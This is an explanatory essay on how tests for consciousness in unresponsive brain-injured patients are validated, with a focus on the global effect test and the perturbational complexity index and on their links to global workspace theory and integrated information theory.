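# Using theories of consciousness to validate tests for consciousness: the global effect test and the perturbational complexity index

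## What a consciousness test is and why it is hard to validate

A consciousness test is a procedure whose result should raise or lower confidence that a system is currently conscious. Researchers designed many of these tests for unresponsive patients and others for animals or AI systems. Some people who survive a severe brain injury come out of coma and go through cycles of sleep and waking, but never answer a question or follow an instruction. Several of the tests for patients measure brain activity because the patients show so little behaviour.

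In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who, five months after a head injury, was awake but showed no sign of awareness. They placed her in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that blood flow rose in much the same regions as in healthy volunteers who did the same tasks. The scanner recorded only blood flow, so inferring that she was conscious requires the further premise that a person cannot keep imagining a game of tennis on request without being conscious. Clinicians readily accept this because they already treat following a spoken command as a sign of consciousness. The corresponding premise is much less obvious when a test measures a wave in the brain's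 electrical activity after an unusual run of sounds, or the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Such tests need an explanation of why these measurements should go with consciousness, and how closely.

Consciousness here means subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), distinguish this from intelligence, self-regulation and voluntary behaviour. A test may look for one of these capacities as evidence of consciousness, but only if there is reason to think that the capacity accompanies experience. Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, add that a test assesses whether a system is conscious at the time of testing, so a system that tests negative could still be conscious under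 other conditions. They also warn that being 60 per cent confident after a test that a patient is conscious does not mean that the patient is 60 per cent conscious.

### The patients and the bedside scale

Neurologists describe these patients by their wakefulness and their awareness. A patient in coma shows neither. A patient with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS) has periods of wakefulness with open eyes but makes only reflex movements. Doctors used to call this the vegetative state, a term from 1972. Laureys, Celesia and colleagues (2010), in *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, proposed the new name partly because the old one invited comparisons with vegetables. They chose "unresponsive" over "unaware" because a doctor can observe that a patient does not respond, while brain recordings had already made strong claims about awareness look risky. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness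 and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* nevertheless defines UWS as wakefulness without awareness, which assumes an answer to the question a consciousness test is supposed to settle.

A patient in the minimally conscious state (MCS) shows slight and fluctuating but definite signs of awareness. Clinicians write "MCS minus" when the signs do not involve language, such as following a moving object with the eyes, and "MCS plus" when the patient follows commands or speaks intelligible words. A patient who can answer simple questions accurately, or use everyday objects for their purpose, has emerged from MCS.

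The standard instrument for telling these conditions apart is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R). An examiner works through 23 items on six subscales: hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. Low items are mostly reflexes, while high items require cognition. The diagnosis depends on which items the patient achieves, so two patients with the same total between 7 and 9 may have different diagnoses, according to *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome*. Steady visual pursuit alone is enough for a diagnosis of MCS. To guard against chance movements, the examiner credits a response to a command only if the patient produces it on at least three of four trials.

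The scale detects many signs of awareness that ordinary observation misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (2009), Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues used it on 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed on a diagnosis of vegetative state. They found signs of awareness in 18 (41 per cent), most often purposeful eye movements.

Locked-in syndrome can look like a disorder of consciousness, although the person is fully conscious. Damage to the brainstem interrupts the pathways from the brain to the muscles, so the person can move little except the eyes. Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years*, describe a man who had a car accident in 1992. Six weeks later a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand to command, but his diagnosis did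 not change. Twenty years later, he was re-examined because the family of the man in the next bed thought he seemed conscious. The team applied the CRS-R seven times in one week. He followed simple commands every time and answered yes-or-no questions accurately on two consecutive occasions, so the team changed the diagnosis to incomplete locked-in syndrome. Repeated testing matters with such patients. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues cite a comparison in which a single CRS-R session missed signs that five sessions revealed in 22 of 62 patients.

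### Recording and stimulating the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, millisecond by millisecond. The response to a single event, such as a sound, is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers repeat the event many times, cut the recording into stretches that start at the same point relative to the event, and average them. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the event tends to cancel out, leaving the averaged response, or event-related potential. Researchers can compare the averages for two kinds of event to tell whether the brain responded to them differently. If a patient drifts in and out of attention, trials without a response shrink the average.

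In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a brief, strong current runs through a coil placed against the head. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field that activates neurons in the cortex underneath, and EEG electrodes record how the activity develops. A usable average typically takes more than 100 pulses with the coil in exactly the same position, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The patient doesn't need to hear, understand or cooperate, which is a large advantage over the tennis task. But the field weakens rapidly with depth, so the pulse acts mainly on the surface of the brain, and a pulse over badly damaged tissue may evoke no response.

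### What a pass and a failure are worth

The sensitivity of a test is the share of conscious systems that pass it. Its specificity is the share of non-conscious systems that fail it. A test can do well on one and badly on the other, in which case a pass and a failure differ in how strong they are as evidence about whether a system is conscious.

Tasks like imagined tennis appear to be of this kind. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from six centres that had given patients such tasks using fMRI, EEG or both. Of 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) passed. The tasks require language, memory and minutes of sustained attention, and the centres had chosen statistical methods that avoid false passes but produce more false failures. In the small studies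 the centres had used to check their methods, between 70 and 100 per cent of healthy volunteers passed.

Some arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose that such a task has a sensitivity of 38 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and take a patient whose chances of being conscious are even. After a pass, the probability that the patient is conscious is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.05), or about 88 per cent. After a failure it is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.95), or about 39 per cent. The pass changes the picture and the failure barely does. (The 95 per cent is an assumption, and the difficulty of replacing it with a measured figure is the main subject of what follows.)

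Conscious people do fail in this way. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, recalls a patient who showed no response on an imagery task in the scanner, later emerged from MCS, and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Deafness, loss of language or exhaustion would have the same effect. Negro and Mudrik also urge caution because a capacity present in one conscious state may be absent in another, as when a dreaming person cannot follow commands.

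A subject can also pass a test without being conscious. Researchers have used the P300, an EEG wave that occurs about 300 milliseconds after an event that stands out, to look for hidden consciousness, but *Illuminating consciousness* cites reports of it in patients in coma. A test that is specific in one population may also not be specific in another. For example, following commands is strong evidence of consciousness in a human, but Bayne and colleagues observe that it would be weak evidence in an AI system.

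### The validation problem

Validating a test means giving reasons to trust it, above all estimates of its sensitivity and specificity. For most medical tests this takes a lot of work, but the method is well understood. For example, a laboratory can check a rapid test for an infection by growing cultures from the same samples and counting how often the two results agree. Tests for consciousness can't be checked this way. As Bayne and colleagues point out, nobody has an independent way of establishing which members of the target population are conscious, and anyone who had one would not need the test.

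Validating a test is difficult when two methods disagree. Bodien and colleagues tested 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, and 60 of them (25 per cent) passed the brain task. A little under half of the 60 had a bedside diagnosis of coma or UWS. If the bedside diagnosis is the standard, these patients are false positives and lower the task's specificity. If the task is right, they are conscious people whom the bedside examination missed. Bodien and colleagues favour the second reading, arguing that such a demanding task seldom produces a false positive. Their argument is sensible, but it depends on a view about what the task requires, which the patient counts cannot establish.

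Schnakers and colleagues faced the same problem with their 18 reclassified patients. If the medical team's consensus is the standard, then 18 of the scale's diagnoses were wrong. They thought it more likely that the scale had detected more behaviour, but acknowledged that they could not rule out errors by the scale.

Researchers can check a test more reliably in consensus cases, where nearly everyone agrees whether consciousness is present. For example, an alert adult who can describe what she sees is conscious, so researchers can easily count how many such adults pass. But the patients who most need a test are not consensus cases, and the pass rate among healthy volunteers may not hold for people with brain damage.

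Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, two of which are especially relevant to tests for consciousness. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The global effect, a difference between the brain's responses to rare and frequent sequences of sounds, illustrates why this is hard to establish. Perez, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness*, cite earlier findings that among healthy people given no instructions, the effect appeared only in those who could report the irregularity in the sounds. We would expect this result if the effect were a marker of conscious experience, but we would expect it just as much if the effect were a marker of the ability to report. A study in which experience and the ability to report always occur together cannot show which of them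 the effect marks.

Criterion validity is how well a test predicts a relevant outcome, which for these patients might be recovery. Perez and colleagues knew the state of 143 surviving patients six months after testing. Of the 40 who had shown a global effect, 32 had recovered consciousness, compared with 60 of the 103 who had not shown it. As a predictor of recovery among survivors, the effect had a specificity of 84 per cent and a sensitivity of 35 per cent.

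These percentages describe how well the effect predicted later recovery, not whether patients were conscious when tested. A patient may be unconscious on the day of the test and recover afterwards, or be conscious that day and deteriorate. Also, 14 of the 40 had already emerged from MCS when they took the test. When the researchers excluded patients who had already emerged, the effect was no longer a statistically significant predictor of recovery.

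### Two tests and their theories

The global effect test relies on global neuronal workspace theory (GNW) for its link with consciousness. According to GNW, information becomes conscious when a long-range brain network makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Detecting that a whole sequence of sounds breaks a pattern is supposed to require this availability.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how hard it is to compress the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. It was inspired by integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the cause-effect structure of a system that cannot be reduced to its parts. In a brain with such a structure, the response should be both widespread and varied.

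A theory can give us reason to trust a test where we have no independent record of consciousness, provided that the theory is credible and the test follows from it. Negro and Mudrik doubt that PCI still needs this support. They think its validity now rests more on its practical success with patients than on IIT, the theory behind it, and that someone who rejects IIT can still use it. But for patients whose consciousness is in dispute, that success can only be measured against a later outcome or another fallible test. It is therefore still unclear whether we should trust each of the two tests because of its theory, its record, or both.

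## How a theory can lend credibility to a test

Someone who trusts a consciousness test because of a theory is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The theory is well supported.
2. According to the theory, what the test detects goes with consciousness.
3. The theory applies to the system that takes the test.

If all of this is true, passing the test is evidence that the system is conscious. Bayne and colleagues call this way of validating a test the theory-based strategy.

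The premise about what the test detects contains two claims, that the theory is right about consciousness and that the test reliably detects what the theory describes. The first could be true without the second. For example, consciousness might depend on sharing information widely across the brain, but a particular brain wave might still be an unreliable sign of such sharing.

"Goes with" is also vague about whether the property is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, takes an example from one version of global workspace theory, on which the messages circulating in the workspace must be consistent with one another. Such consistency might be necessary for consciousness, but finding it alone in a system would be very weak evidence that the system is conscious.

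### The case for relying on theory

Negro and Mudrik list the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientists Hakwan Lau, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch among those who think that tests should rest on theories. One alternative is to judge a test by our existing opinions about which things are conscious. We would reject a test that classed spoons as conscious and dogs as unconscious. But if a houseplant passed several tests that had given sensible results until then, it would be unclear whether to conclude that the plant is conscious or that the tests are bad.

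One proposed test for consciousness is whether an animal will put up with something unpleasant for a reward. The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, passes it. Liz Irvine concluded that the test is invalid because such a simple animal could not be conscious. Negro and Mudrik object that validating tests in this way assumes what the tests are supposed to establish. A good theory would let us assess the test without first deciding whether the worm is conscious.

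Theories can also explain why a marker should be reliable. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, observe that the cerebral cortex gives rise to consciousness and the cerebellum does not, although the cerebellum has more neurons and appears to be just as complicated. Someone who knew only that conscious people have many active neurons would have no reason to distinguish between the two structures. Some researchers use flexible learning as a marker of consciousness in animals, but *Consciousness at sea* argues that there is little reason to think this marker is reliable without a theoretical basis. The same paper also warns that choosing a theory first can settle by definition which animals are conscious. For example, a theory on which consciousness requires language would rule out consciousness in all nonhuman animals before anyone had examined them.

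The most important argument for using theory concerns cases where we lack other evidence. Tononi and Koch hold that the more IIT succeeds where we are fairly confident about whether someone is conscious, the more we can use it where we are less confident. Other sciences often extend theories in this way. Astronomers test their account of how elements emit and absorb light on laboratory samples, then use it to work out what distant stars are made of. This inference is widely accepted, even though nobody can check it against a sample from those stars. The strength of the argument for consciousness depends on whether any theory of consciousness is as well tested as the theory of light, and whether the patients are as similar to healthy adults in the relevant respects as hydrogen in a star is to hydrogen in a flask.

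De Weerd adds that a theory can give us a principled reason to count failing a test as evidence against consciousness. If we know what consciousness does and what structure it needs to do it, then the absence of that structure is evidence that consciousness is absent. A list of features that conscious people share doesn't support this inference, since some of those features may not be necessary for consciousness.

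De Weerd mainly aims to answer the common objection that theories built on human evidence leave open how closely another system must resemble us to be conscious. He proposes using several readings of a theory at once and giving each a weight. In his illustration, a system with the full human workspace, including memory, planning and verbal report, might have a probability of 0.9 of being conscious, and a system that merely shares information widely might have a probability of 0.2. A defender of the theory can then draw conclusions without first choosing the one correct reading.

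These figures assume that the theory is true. De Weerd accepts that if we have little confidence in a theory, finding its marker should not change our minds much. He also accepts that if we have very little confidence in every theory, it is too early to use any of them in this way. No theory is generally accepted at present. His defence therefore shows how someone could use a good theory, but it does not settle whether any existing theory is good enough.

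### An example with invented numbers

Confidence in a theory affects the value of a pass in a way that we can calculate. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* gives the rule in terms of odds, where odds of 3 to 7 correspond to a probability of 0.3:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate among the conscious ÷ pass rate among the unconscious)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test for unresponsive patients draws on some theory. If the theory is true, 80 per cent of conscious patients and 5 per cent of unconscious patients pass. If the theory is false, the test still detects something loosely related to consciousness, so 50 per cent of conscious patients and 30 per cent of unconscious patients pass. Before the test, a doctor thinks her patient has a 0.3 probability of being conscious.

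If she is certain of the theory, a pass multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16. The odds rise from 3:7 to 48:7, a probability of 0.87. If she is certain the theory is false, a pass multiplies the odds by only 50/30, and the probability rises to 0.42. If her credence in the theory (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) is 0.5, she should average the pass rates before applying the rule.

| Credence in the theory | Conscious patients who pass | Unconscious patients who pass | Probability of consciousness after a pass | Probability after a failure |
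|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 17.5% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.42 | 0.23 |

So the same result from the same patient could leave the doctor nearly convinced or still thinking the patient is probably unconscious, depending on what she thinks of the theory. Even a small doubt, such as a credence of 0.9 in the theory, lowers the probability of consciousness after a pass from 0.87 to 0.81. This is mostly because it raises the expected rate of false passes from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and when that rate is low, a small increase makes a pass much weaker evidence.

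The column for failures bears on what de Weerd calls the asymmetry thesis, the view that finding a marker can change our confidence that a system is conscious but failing to find it cannot. Taken literally, this can't be right for a test with two outcomes. The probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, so if a pass would raise it, a failure must lower it. What can happen is that a failure lowers it very little, as with imagined tennis. (If the doctor discovers that her patient is deaf, a failure on a test that uses sounds becomes uninformative, but that is because she has learned something else.)

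The arithmetic only ensures that the doctor's opinions are consistent with one another. Whether they are calibrated is a separate question, as *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* explains. If they are, about 60 per cent of the patients to whom she gives a probability of 0.6 are conscious. To check this, she would have to know which of those patients are conscious.

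### How closely a test follows from a theory

People use "follows from" and "based on" for quite different relations between a test and a theory. In the strictest case, the theory entails that any system that passes the test is conscious. IIT allows such a test in principle. According to *Integrated information theory* (Tononi 2015), its postulates let us derive, for any system in a given state, whether it is conscious, how conscious it is, and which experience it is having. If someone could carry out this derivation for a patient's brain, the result would be as credible as IIT and the measurements used.

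In practice nobody can do this for a human brain, so researchers may try to approximate the quantity in the theory with one they can measure. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI partly because the existing theoretical indices worked only for simple simulated systems or under very restrictive assumptions. Researchers who use an approximation need separate evidence that the measured quantity rises and falls with the theoretical one. Without that evidence, we would have little reason to trust the test even if we were certain of the theory.

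In other cases the theory only inspired the test, by suggesting where researchers should look. Whether the theory is true then doesn't determine whether the test works.

In the invented example, the closeness of the link is how much the theory changes the pass rates. Suppose the link is loose, so that 60 per cent of conscious patients and 20 per cent of unconscious patients pass if the theory is true, while the rates if it is false stay at 50 and 30 per cent. Then even a doctor who is certain of the theory should put the probability that a patient who passes is conscious at only 0.56. The closeness of the link also determines how much a bad result should count against the theory. If alert, healthy adults regularly failed a test that had been correctly deduced from a theory, then either the theory would be false or the equipment faulty, but if the theory had merely inspired the test, its defenders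 could reasonably discount the failures.

Published descriptions of the two tests don't settle how closely each is linked to a theory. Casali and colleagues call PCI "theoretically based" and "theory-driven", whereas Bayne and colleagues write that IIT was its "initial inspiration", even though Marcello Massimini is an author of both papers. Bayne and colleagues also say that support for the global effect test has been sought in workspace theory, which is too vague to show how strong that support is. To find out, one has to compare what the theory requires with what the test measures.

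### When researchers have measured the error rates

Suppose researchers give the test to a very large group of patients, somehow establish which of them are conscious, and find that 75 per cent of the conscious patients and 10 per cent of the unconscious ones pass. If a new patient from the same population has a prior probability of 0.3 of being conscious, a pass raises that probability to 0.76. This holds whether the doctor's credence in the theory is 0.9 or 0.1, because the theory affected her answer only through her estimates of the error rates, and she now knows those rates.

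The theory still matters when she moves to a population where nobody has measured the rates. Suppose that the measured rates carry over to the new population if the theory is true, and that the rates there are 50 and 30 per cent if it is false. A pass then gives a probability of consciousness of 0.72 if her credence in the theory is 0.9, and 0.57 if it is 0.5. Two doctors who agreed about the original patients could therefore reasonably disagree about the new ones because they differ in their credence in the theory.

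Negro and Mudrik describe extrapolation as the problem of knowing which differences between two populations matter. They recommend reasoning that combines analogy with explanation. Scientists came to understand sound as a wave because it behaves like waves in water, and because this similarity explains what they observed. Similarly, we might infer that a new system is conscious if its features correspond to features of conscious humans that either explain consciousness or are explained by it. A theory can help us identify these features. If a theory implies that consciousness depends on long-range connections in the brain, then damage to those connections, unlike a broken leg, is a reason to doubt that the rates measured in one population apply to another.

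Researchers rarely know which patients are conscious. *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, a systematic review of methods for analysing brain signals in disorders of consciousness, covers 30 studies, 18 of which treated the bedside diagnosis as correct. A model trained on these diagnoses may reproduce the clinicians' mistakes. The other 12 studies avoided that problem by using later outcomes, such as whether the patient woke up, but these don't establish whether the patient was conscious when tested. Theory therefore keeps some role even in populations that researchers have already studied, because the reported error rates depend on an imperfect standard.

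### Counting the same evidence twice

Experiments with a test can also be evidence about the theory behind it. This is legitimate, but one result can then easily be counted twice.

With the same invented numbers, suppose the doctor starts with a credence of 0.5 in the theory and then reads a small study in which 2 of 20 patients known to be unconscious passed the test. The probability of this result is about 0.19 if the true rate of false passes is 5 per cent, as the theory implies, and about 0.03 if the rate is 30 per cent. The result is nearly seven times as probable if the theory is true, so her credence should rise to 0.87. If her own patient then passes, the probability that he is conscious is 0.80.

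Suppose a colleague tells her there are two reasons to trust the test: a theory with a credence of 0.87 and a study in which few unconscious patients passed. If she treats the study as a further reason and updates on it again, her credence in the theory rises to 0.98 and the probability for her patient rises to 0.86. The extra confidence is a mistake, because nobody has tested any more patients.

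In real debates the mistake is harder to spot, because a theory's support usually comes from many experiments that nobody has sorted by whether they used the test. A reader who learns that a theory has good empirical support, and that a test based on it performs well, should ask how much of that support would remain without the experiments that used the test. Only the remaining support is an independent reason to trust the test in the population those experiments studied.

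### Whether the argument is circular

Double counting exaggerates existing support, but Bayne and colleagues raise the more serious worry that there may be no support at all. To justify a theory of consciousness, we have to check its predictions about which systems are conscious, and for that we seem to need tests. If we then use the theory to justify those tests, we are reasoning in a circle. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* treats this as the core methodological problem in testing theories of consciousness. Its example is two hypotheses that disagree about whether an inactive brain could be conscious. An experiment could decide between them only if researchers could tell from the outside whether such a brain is conscious.

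One reply is to test theories on consensus cases alone. A researcher can show pictures to healthy volunteers so briefly that they notice only some of them, then compare the volunteers' brain activity when they do and don't report seeing a picture. The researcher has to trust what alert adults report about their experience, but doesn't have to rely on a disputed test. Tononi and Koch offer a version of this reply when they propose starting from situations in which we are fairly confident.

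Bayne and colleagues agree that the reply would remove the circularity if it succeeded, but they doubt that it does, because we would still have to justify extending the theory from consensus cases to other cases.

Two theories can have the same implications for every consensus case but different implications for patients. Suppose that on one theory consciousness requires the ability to report, and on another it doesn't. Healthy volunteers have both experience and the ability to report, so their results fit both theories. A test's credibility for patients therefore depends entirely on the premise that the theory applies to the system tested, and results from volunteers cannot establish that premise.

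The other reply accepts that the reasoning is circular but denies that the circle is vicious. Researchers could develop theories and tests together, using each to correct the other. A theory with some initial support would lead them to trust certain tests, and surprising results from those tests would lead them to revise the theory, which could in turn change which tests they trust. This process can lend credibility to the theory and the tests only if both could be shown to be wrong.

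SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness science undetermined* (2019), a blog post about an argument by the philosopher Matthias Michel, describes how this can go wrong. When a detection method's results conflict with a theory, a defender of the theory can discount the method. Ned Block, for instance, discounts self-report where it misses contents that he believes people experience, and Tononi accepts that a set of inactive logic gates could be conscious even though no accepted method would detect it. Either may be right, but if theorists always respond this way, test results never correct a theory. It would help if they agreed before an experiment on which results would count against their theories.

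PCI is a case in which a theory and a test support each other. Casali and colleagues present the index as an application of theoretical principles, and at the end of their paper they argue that its apparent usefulness supports the idea that consciousness is linked to complexity. This isn't circular in itself, because they set the scale for PCI using healthy people who were awake, deeply asleep or under anaesthetic, and judged which of them were conscious without appealing to IIT. The idea gained support because it led to a prediction that succeeded in these consensus cases.

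That support cannot be used as a further reason to trust PCI in sleeping or anaesthetised volunteers, since that would count the same evidence twice. The idea that gained support is also much broader than IIT. Negro and Mudrik note that PCI is compatible with other theories on which consciousness requires widespread connections in space and time. When several theories lead us to expect the same result, that result does little to favour one over the others.

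### Extending a test that people already accept

A test can also gain credibility without a theory. Bayne and colleagues describe a redeployment strategy, in which researchers argue that a new test is a variant of one that people already accept. The standard example is the tennis task, a version of the bedside command-following test in which only a scanner can detect the response. Anyone who accepts the bedside test therefore has a good reason to accept the tennis task, whatever their theory of consciousness.

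The argument is persuasive because it requires so little, but this also limits it. It gives no reason to extend a test to populations in which the original test isn't accepted. It also takes the original test for granted, although some people follow commands during epileptic absence seizures, when they appear to lose consciousness. Bayne and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether these people are fully unconscious, and that they seem to manage only well-practised movements such as walking or clenching a fist. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on further views about what consciousness is needed for.

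One could avoid the question by defining anything that reliably follows commands as conscious. Bayne and colleagues use the term "deflationary" for views on which we can work out the nature of consciousness in this way, without empirical research. But a definition would satisfy few people who want to know whether there is something it is like to be a patient.

Redeployment does little to validate PCI, because no bedside examination resembles measuring the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The global effect is somewhat closer to ordinary signs of attention, but no item on the bedside scale tests whether a patient has noticed a change in a pattern of sounds.

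### Consciousness as a natural kind

Bayne and colleagues favour a third approach, the iterative natural kind strategy. A natural kind is a category whose members share an underlying nature, unlike a category such as "things worth more than a hundred dollars", which reflects only our interests. Gold is a natural kind because everything with atomic number 79 has many other properties in common. People recognised gold by its colour and softness long before they knew about atomic numbers, and the discovery let them correct their earlier judgements. Negro and Mudrik think consciousness is probably more like a biological kind, in which a mechanism keeps a cluster of properties together and no single property has to be essential.

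The strategy starts with consensus cases. Researchers give healthy adults several tests and see which tests agree. They then give the same tests to a neighbouring population, such as patients with brain injuries, along with any new tests that suit it. They begin with the confidence they had in each test among healthy adults. If four tests agreed in healthy adults but one gives a different result from the other three in patients, researchers should trust it less in patients, and perhaps a little less in healthy adults too. They then use their revised confidence as the starting point for a population less like us.

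Agreement between tests is the strongest evidence when the tests would go wrong for different reasons. The tennis task and the global effect test both require hearing, so a deaf patient is likely to fail both, and their agreement would be weak evidence about whether she is conscious. PCI has different weaknesses, so if it agrees with the global effect test about a patient, a shared fault is a less likely explanation.

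When tests disagree, researchers have to decide which result is more likely to be wrong. Bayne and colleagues consider a patient who produces mental imagery on command but shows no sign of following a story. If unconscious patients hardly ever pass the imagery task, and conscious patients often lose track of stories, the patient is probably conscious. But this reasoning depends on estimates of the tests' error rates, which the procedure is supposed to supply. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are hard to obtain, but think that stating them will at least make researchers' assumptions visible.

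Their model for this is the history of the thermometer. People could feel that some things were hotter than others before they had instruments, and those feelings guided the first thermometers. Today we trust the thermometer over the feeling. If lukewarm water feels hot to someone who has just come in from the snow, we say she is mistaken. Thermometer readings still match the most obvious of the old judgements, such as that boiling water is hotter than ice.

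Early makers of thermometers faced a circular problem much like the one in consciousness science. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, they already had to know its temperature. De Weerd takes his account of how science escapes such circles from the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Chang argues that neither theories nor observations justify themselves. In his view, scientists start with imperfect versions of both and improve them gradually, with each stage correcting the last.

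The comparison with thermometers shows that a science can start from fallible judgements and later correct them, but it is less clear whether consciousness science will do so. Almost anyone can touch a cup and roughly judge its temperature, so people could check the first thermometers against how a huge range of objects felt. Our rough ways of judging consciousness, such as asking people, fail for the patients whom the tests are for. *On the measurability of consciousness* finds no conceptual obstacle to a calibration standard for systems that we assume can be conscious, but says that work on one is at a very early stage and that no standard is widely accepted.

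The strategy could also help with the problem that experience and the ability to report usually occur together. *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* proposes a systematic search for whatever underlies our successful predictions about conscious people. If researchers found only a mechanism that makes information available for report and reasoning, that would be strong evidence that experience always accompanies such availability. This would answer the complaint that the global effect test detects only the ability to report. If they found a second mechanism, the complaint would be serious. Researchers using this approach would have to discover whether experience always accompanies availability, whereas someone who starts from GNW has already assumed that it does.

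### Objections to the natural kind strategy

Some critics doubt that the strategy will converge on anything. Researchers disagree about which ordinary signs of consciousness to start from, and some argue that the evidence already points to a mixture of processes with no single nature. Bayne and colleagues think the most pressing objection is that consciousness may have one underlying nature in humans and others elsewhere, just as clocks can work by springs, pendulums or quartz. A method that starts with the signs of consciousness in humans would find the human version and could miss the rest.

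The first of their three replies is that anyone who rejects deflationary views has to begin with consensus cases and work outwards, so the initial focus on humans is unavoidable. This seems right, although it shows only that the rival methods share the problem. Researchers can also start with humans and still study other species. When critics urged researchers to study animals to test the boundaries of consciousness, Bayne, Fleming and colleagues (2024) replied that they could not agree more.

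They also reply that we have no evidence so far that consciousness has several underlying natures, and can set the possibility aside until we do. This reply is weaker, because researchers who look for consciousness only by signs first found in humans would be unlikely to come across a very different form of it. We should therefore expect to lack evidence whether or not such forms exist. The objection matters less for adults with brain injuries, who have human brains, than for an octopus or a machine. But severe damage can reorganise a brain, and a sign that is reliable in healthy people may no longer be reliable after such a change.

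Finally, they reply that the strategy may already be working. Measures of complexity have distinguished between states of consciousness in sleep, anaesthesia, hallucinatory states and coma, which is roughly what we would expect if they were tracking a single natural kind. PCI is one of the most prominent of these measures, and its record can count in favour of treating consciousness as a natural kind. But anyone who uses PCI's record this way can't then cite the strategy's success as a separate reason to trust PCI.

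## From global neuronal workspace theory to the global effect test

GNW is about conscious access, the step by which a particular sound, sight or thought becomes conscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that information is conscious when it is globally available. *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* (Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache, 2011) describes how networks of neurons could make information globally available.

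### How information enters the workspace

According to global neuronal workspace theory, the cortex contains many specialised processors. Each does one kind of job, such as analysing the pitch of a sound, and its neurons connect mostly with others nearby. Many processors work at the same time, typically unconsciously.

The workspace is a separate network of neurons with long axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to another. These axons link distant areas of the cortex in both directions. They are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and in parts of the parietal, temporal and cingulate cortex. Because the network is spread out, conscious information doesn't come together in any single place in the brain.

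Suppose someone hears a tone. From about 100 to 300 milliseconds afterwards, signals pass up through a series of processors, but the person is not yet conscious of the tone. Several representations can be active at this stage and compete for the workspace. The outcome depends partly on the person's goals and attention. If the tone wins, workspace neurons send signals back to the processors that represent it. Those processors then respond more strongly and send stronger signals up again, so the activity soon sustains itself. Dehaene and colleagues call this ignition. Some workspace neurons fire while the others are inhibited, which prevents a second representation from igniting at the same time.

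The workspace then broadcasts the tone to other processors, including those for memory, evaluation and movement, which is why the person can remember the tone or say that she heard it. According to Dehaene and colleagues, this selection, amplification and broadcasting is what we experience as becoming conscious of something. With this claim, GNW assumes that experience always accompanies availability.

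Dehaene and colleagues also simulated four areas arranged in a hierarchy, with fast connections up and slower ones back down. The same brief pulse died out on one trial and caused ignition on another, depending on random fluctuations in the network's activity. Early activity rose steadily with the strength of the stimulus, but late activity was all or nothing. The simulations did not include the broadcast itself, which the modellers assumed would follow. The simulations show that a network with these connections can ignite, but not that experience accompanies ignition.

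In further simulations, the modellers varied a current representing the brainstem signals that keep the cortex awake. With a weaker current, a stimulus had to be stronger to cause ignition, and with a very weak current, even long, intense stimuli did not cause it. Dehaene and colleagues compare this last result with UWS, in which a stimulus may activate early sensory areas without activity spreading to the prefrontal and parietal regions.

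### What the theory predicts

GNW predicts that the brain activity specific to conscious processing is late, widespread and sustained. Unconscious processing should be briefer and should not involve coordinated activity across distant areas.

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, compared the two in ten patients who had electrodes inside their brains. The patients saw words that flashed up briefly. On some trials another image masked the word, so that they did not consciously see it. Masked words still activated several cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity over long distances. Visible words produced sustained voltage changes, particularly in the prefrontal cortex, and distant areas became more synchronised. This is good evidence that something like ignition happens when people consciously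 see a word. It is weaker evidence that ignition is what makes them conscious of it, because those who saw a word could also report it. (Direct tests of GNW against rival theories are a separate matter, which comes later.)

The global effect test also relies on a prediction about memory. A sensory trace fades quickly, whereas an ignited representation can last for as long as the workspace keeps it active. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues (2012), in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities*, list three things that seem to occur only with conscious processing: active maintenance of information in working memory, strategic processing of that information, and spontaneous intentional behaviour. They restrict this claim to contents that a person could report, so it doesn't cover any experience that cannot be reported.

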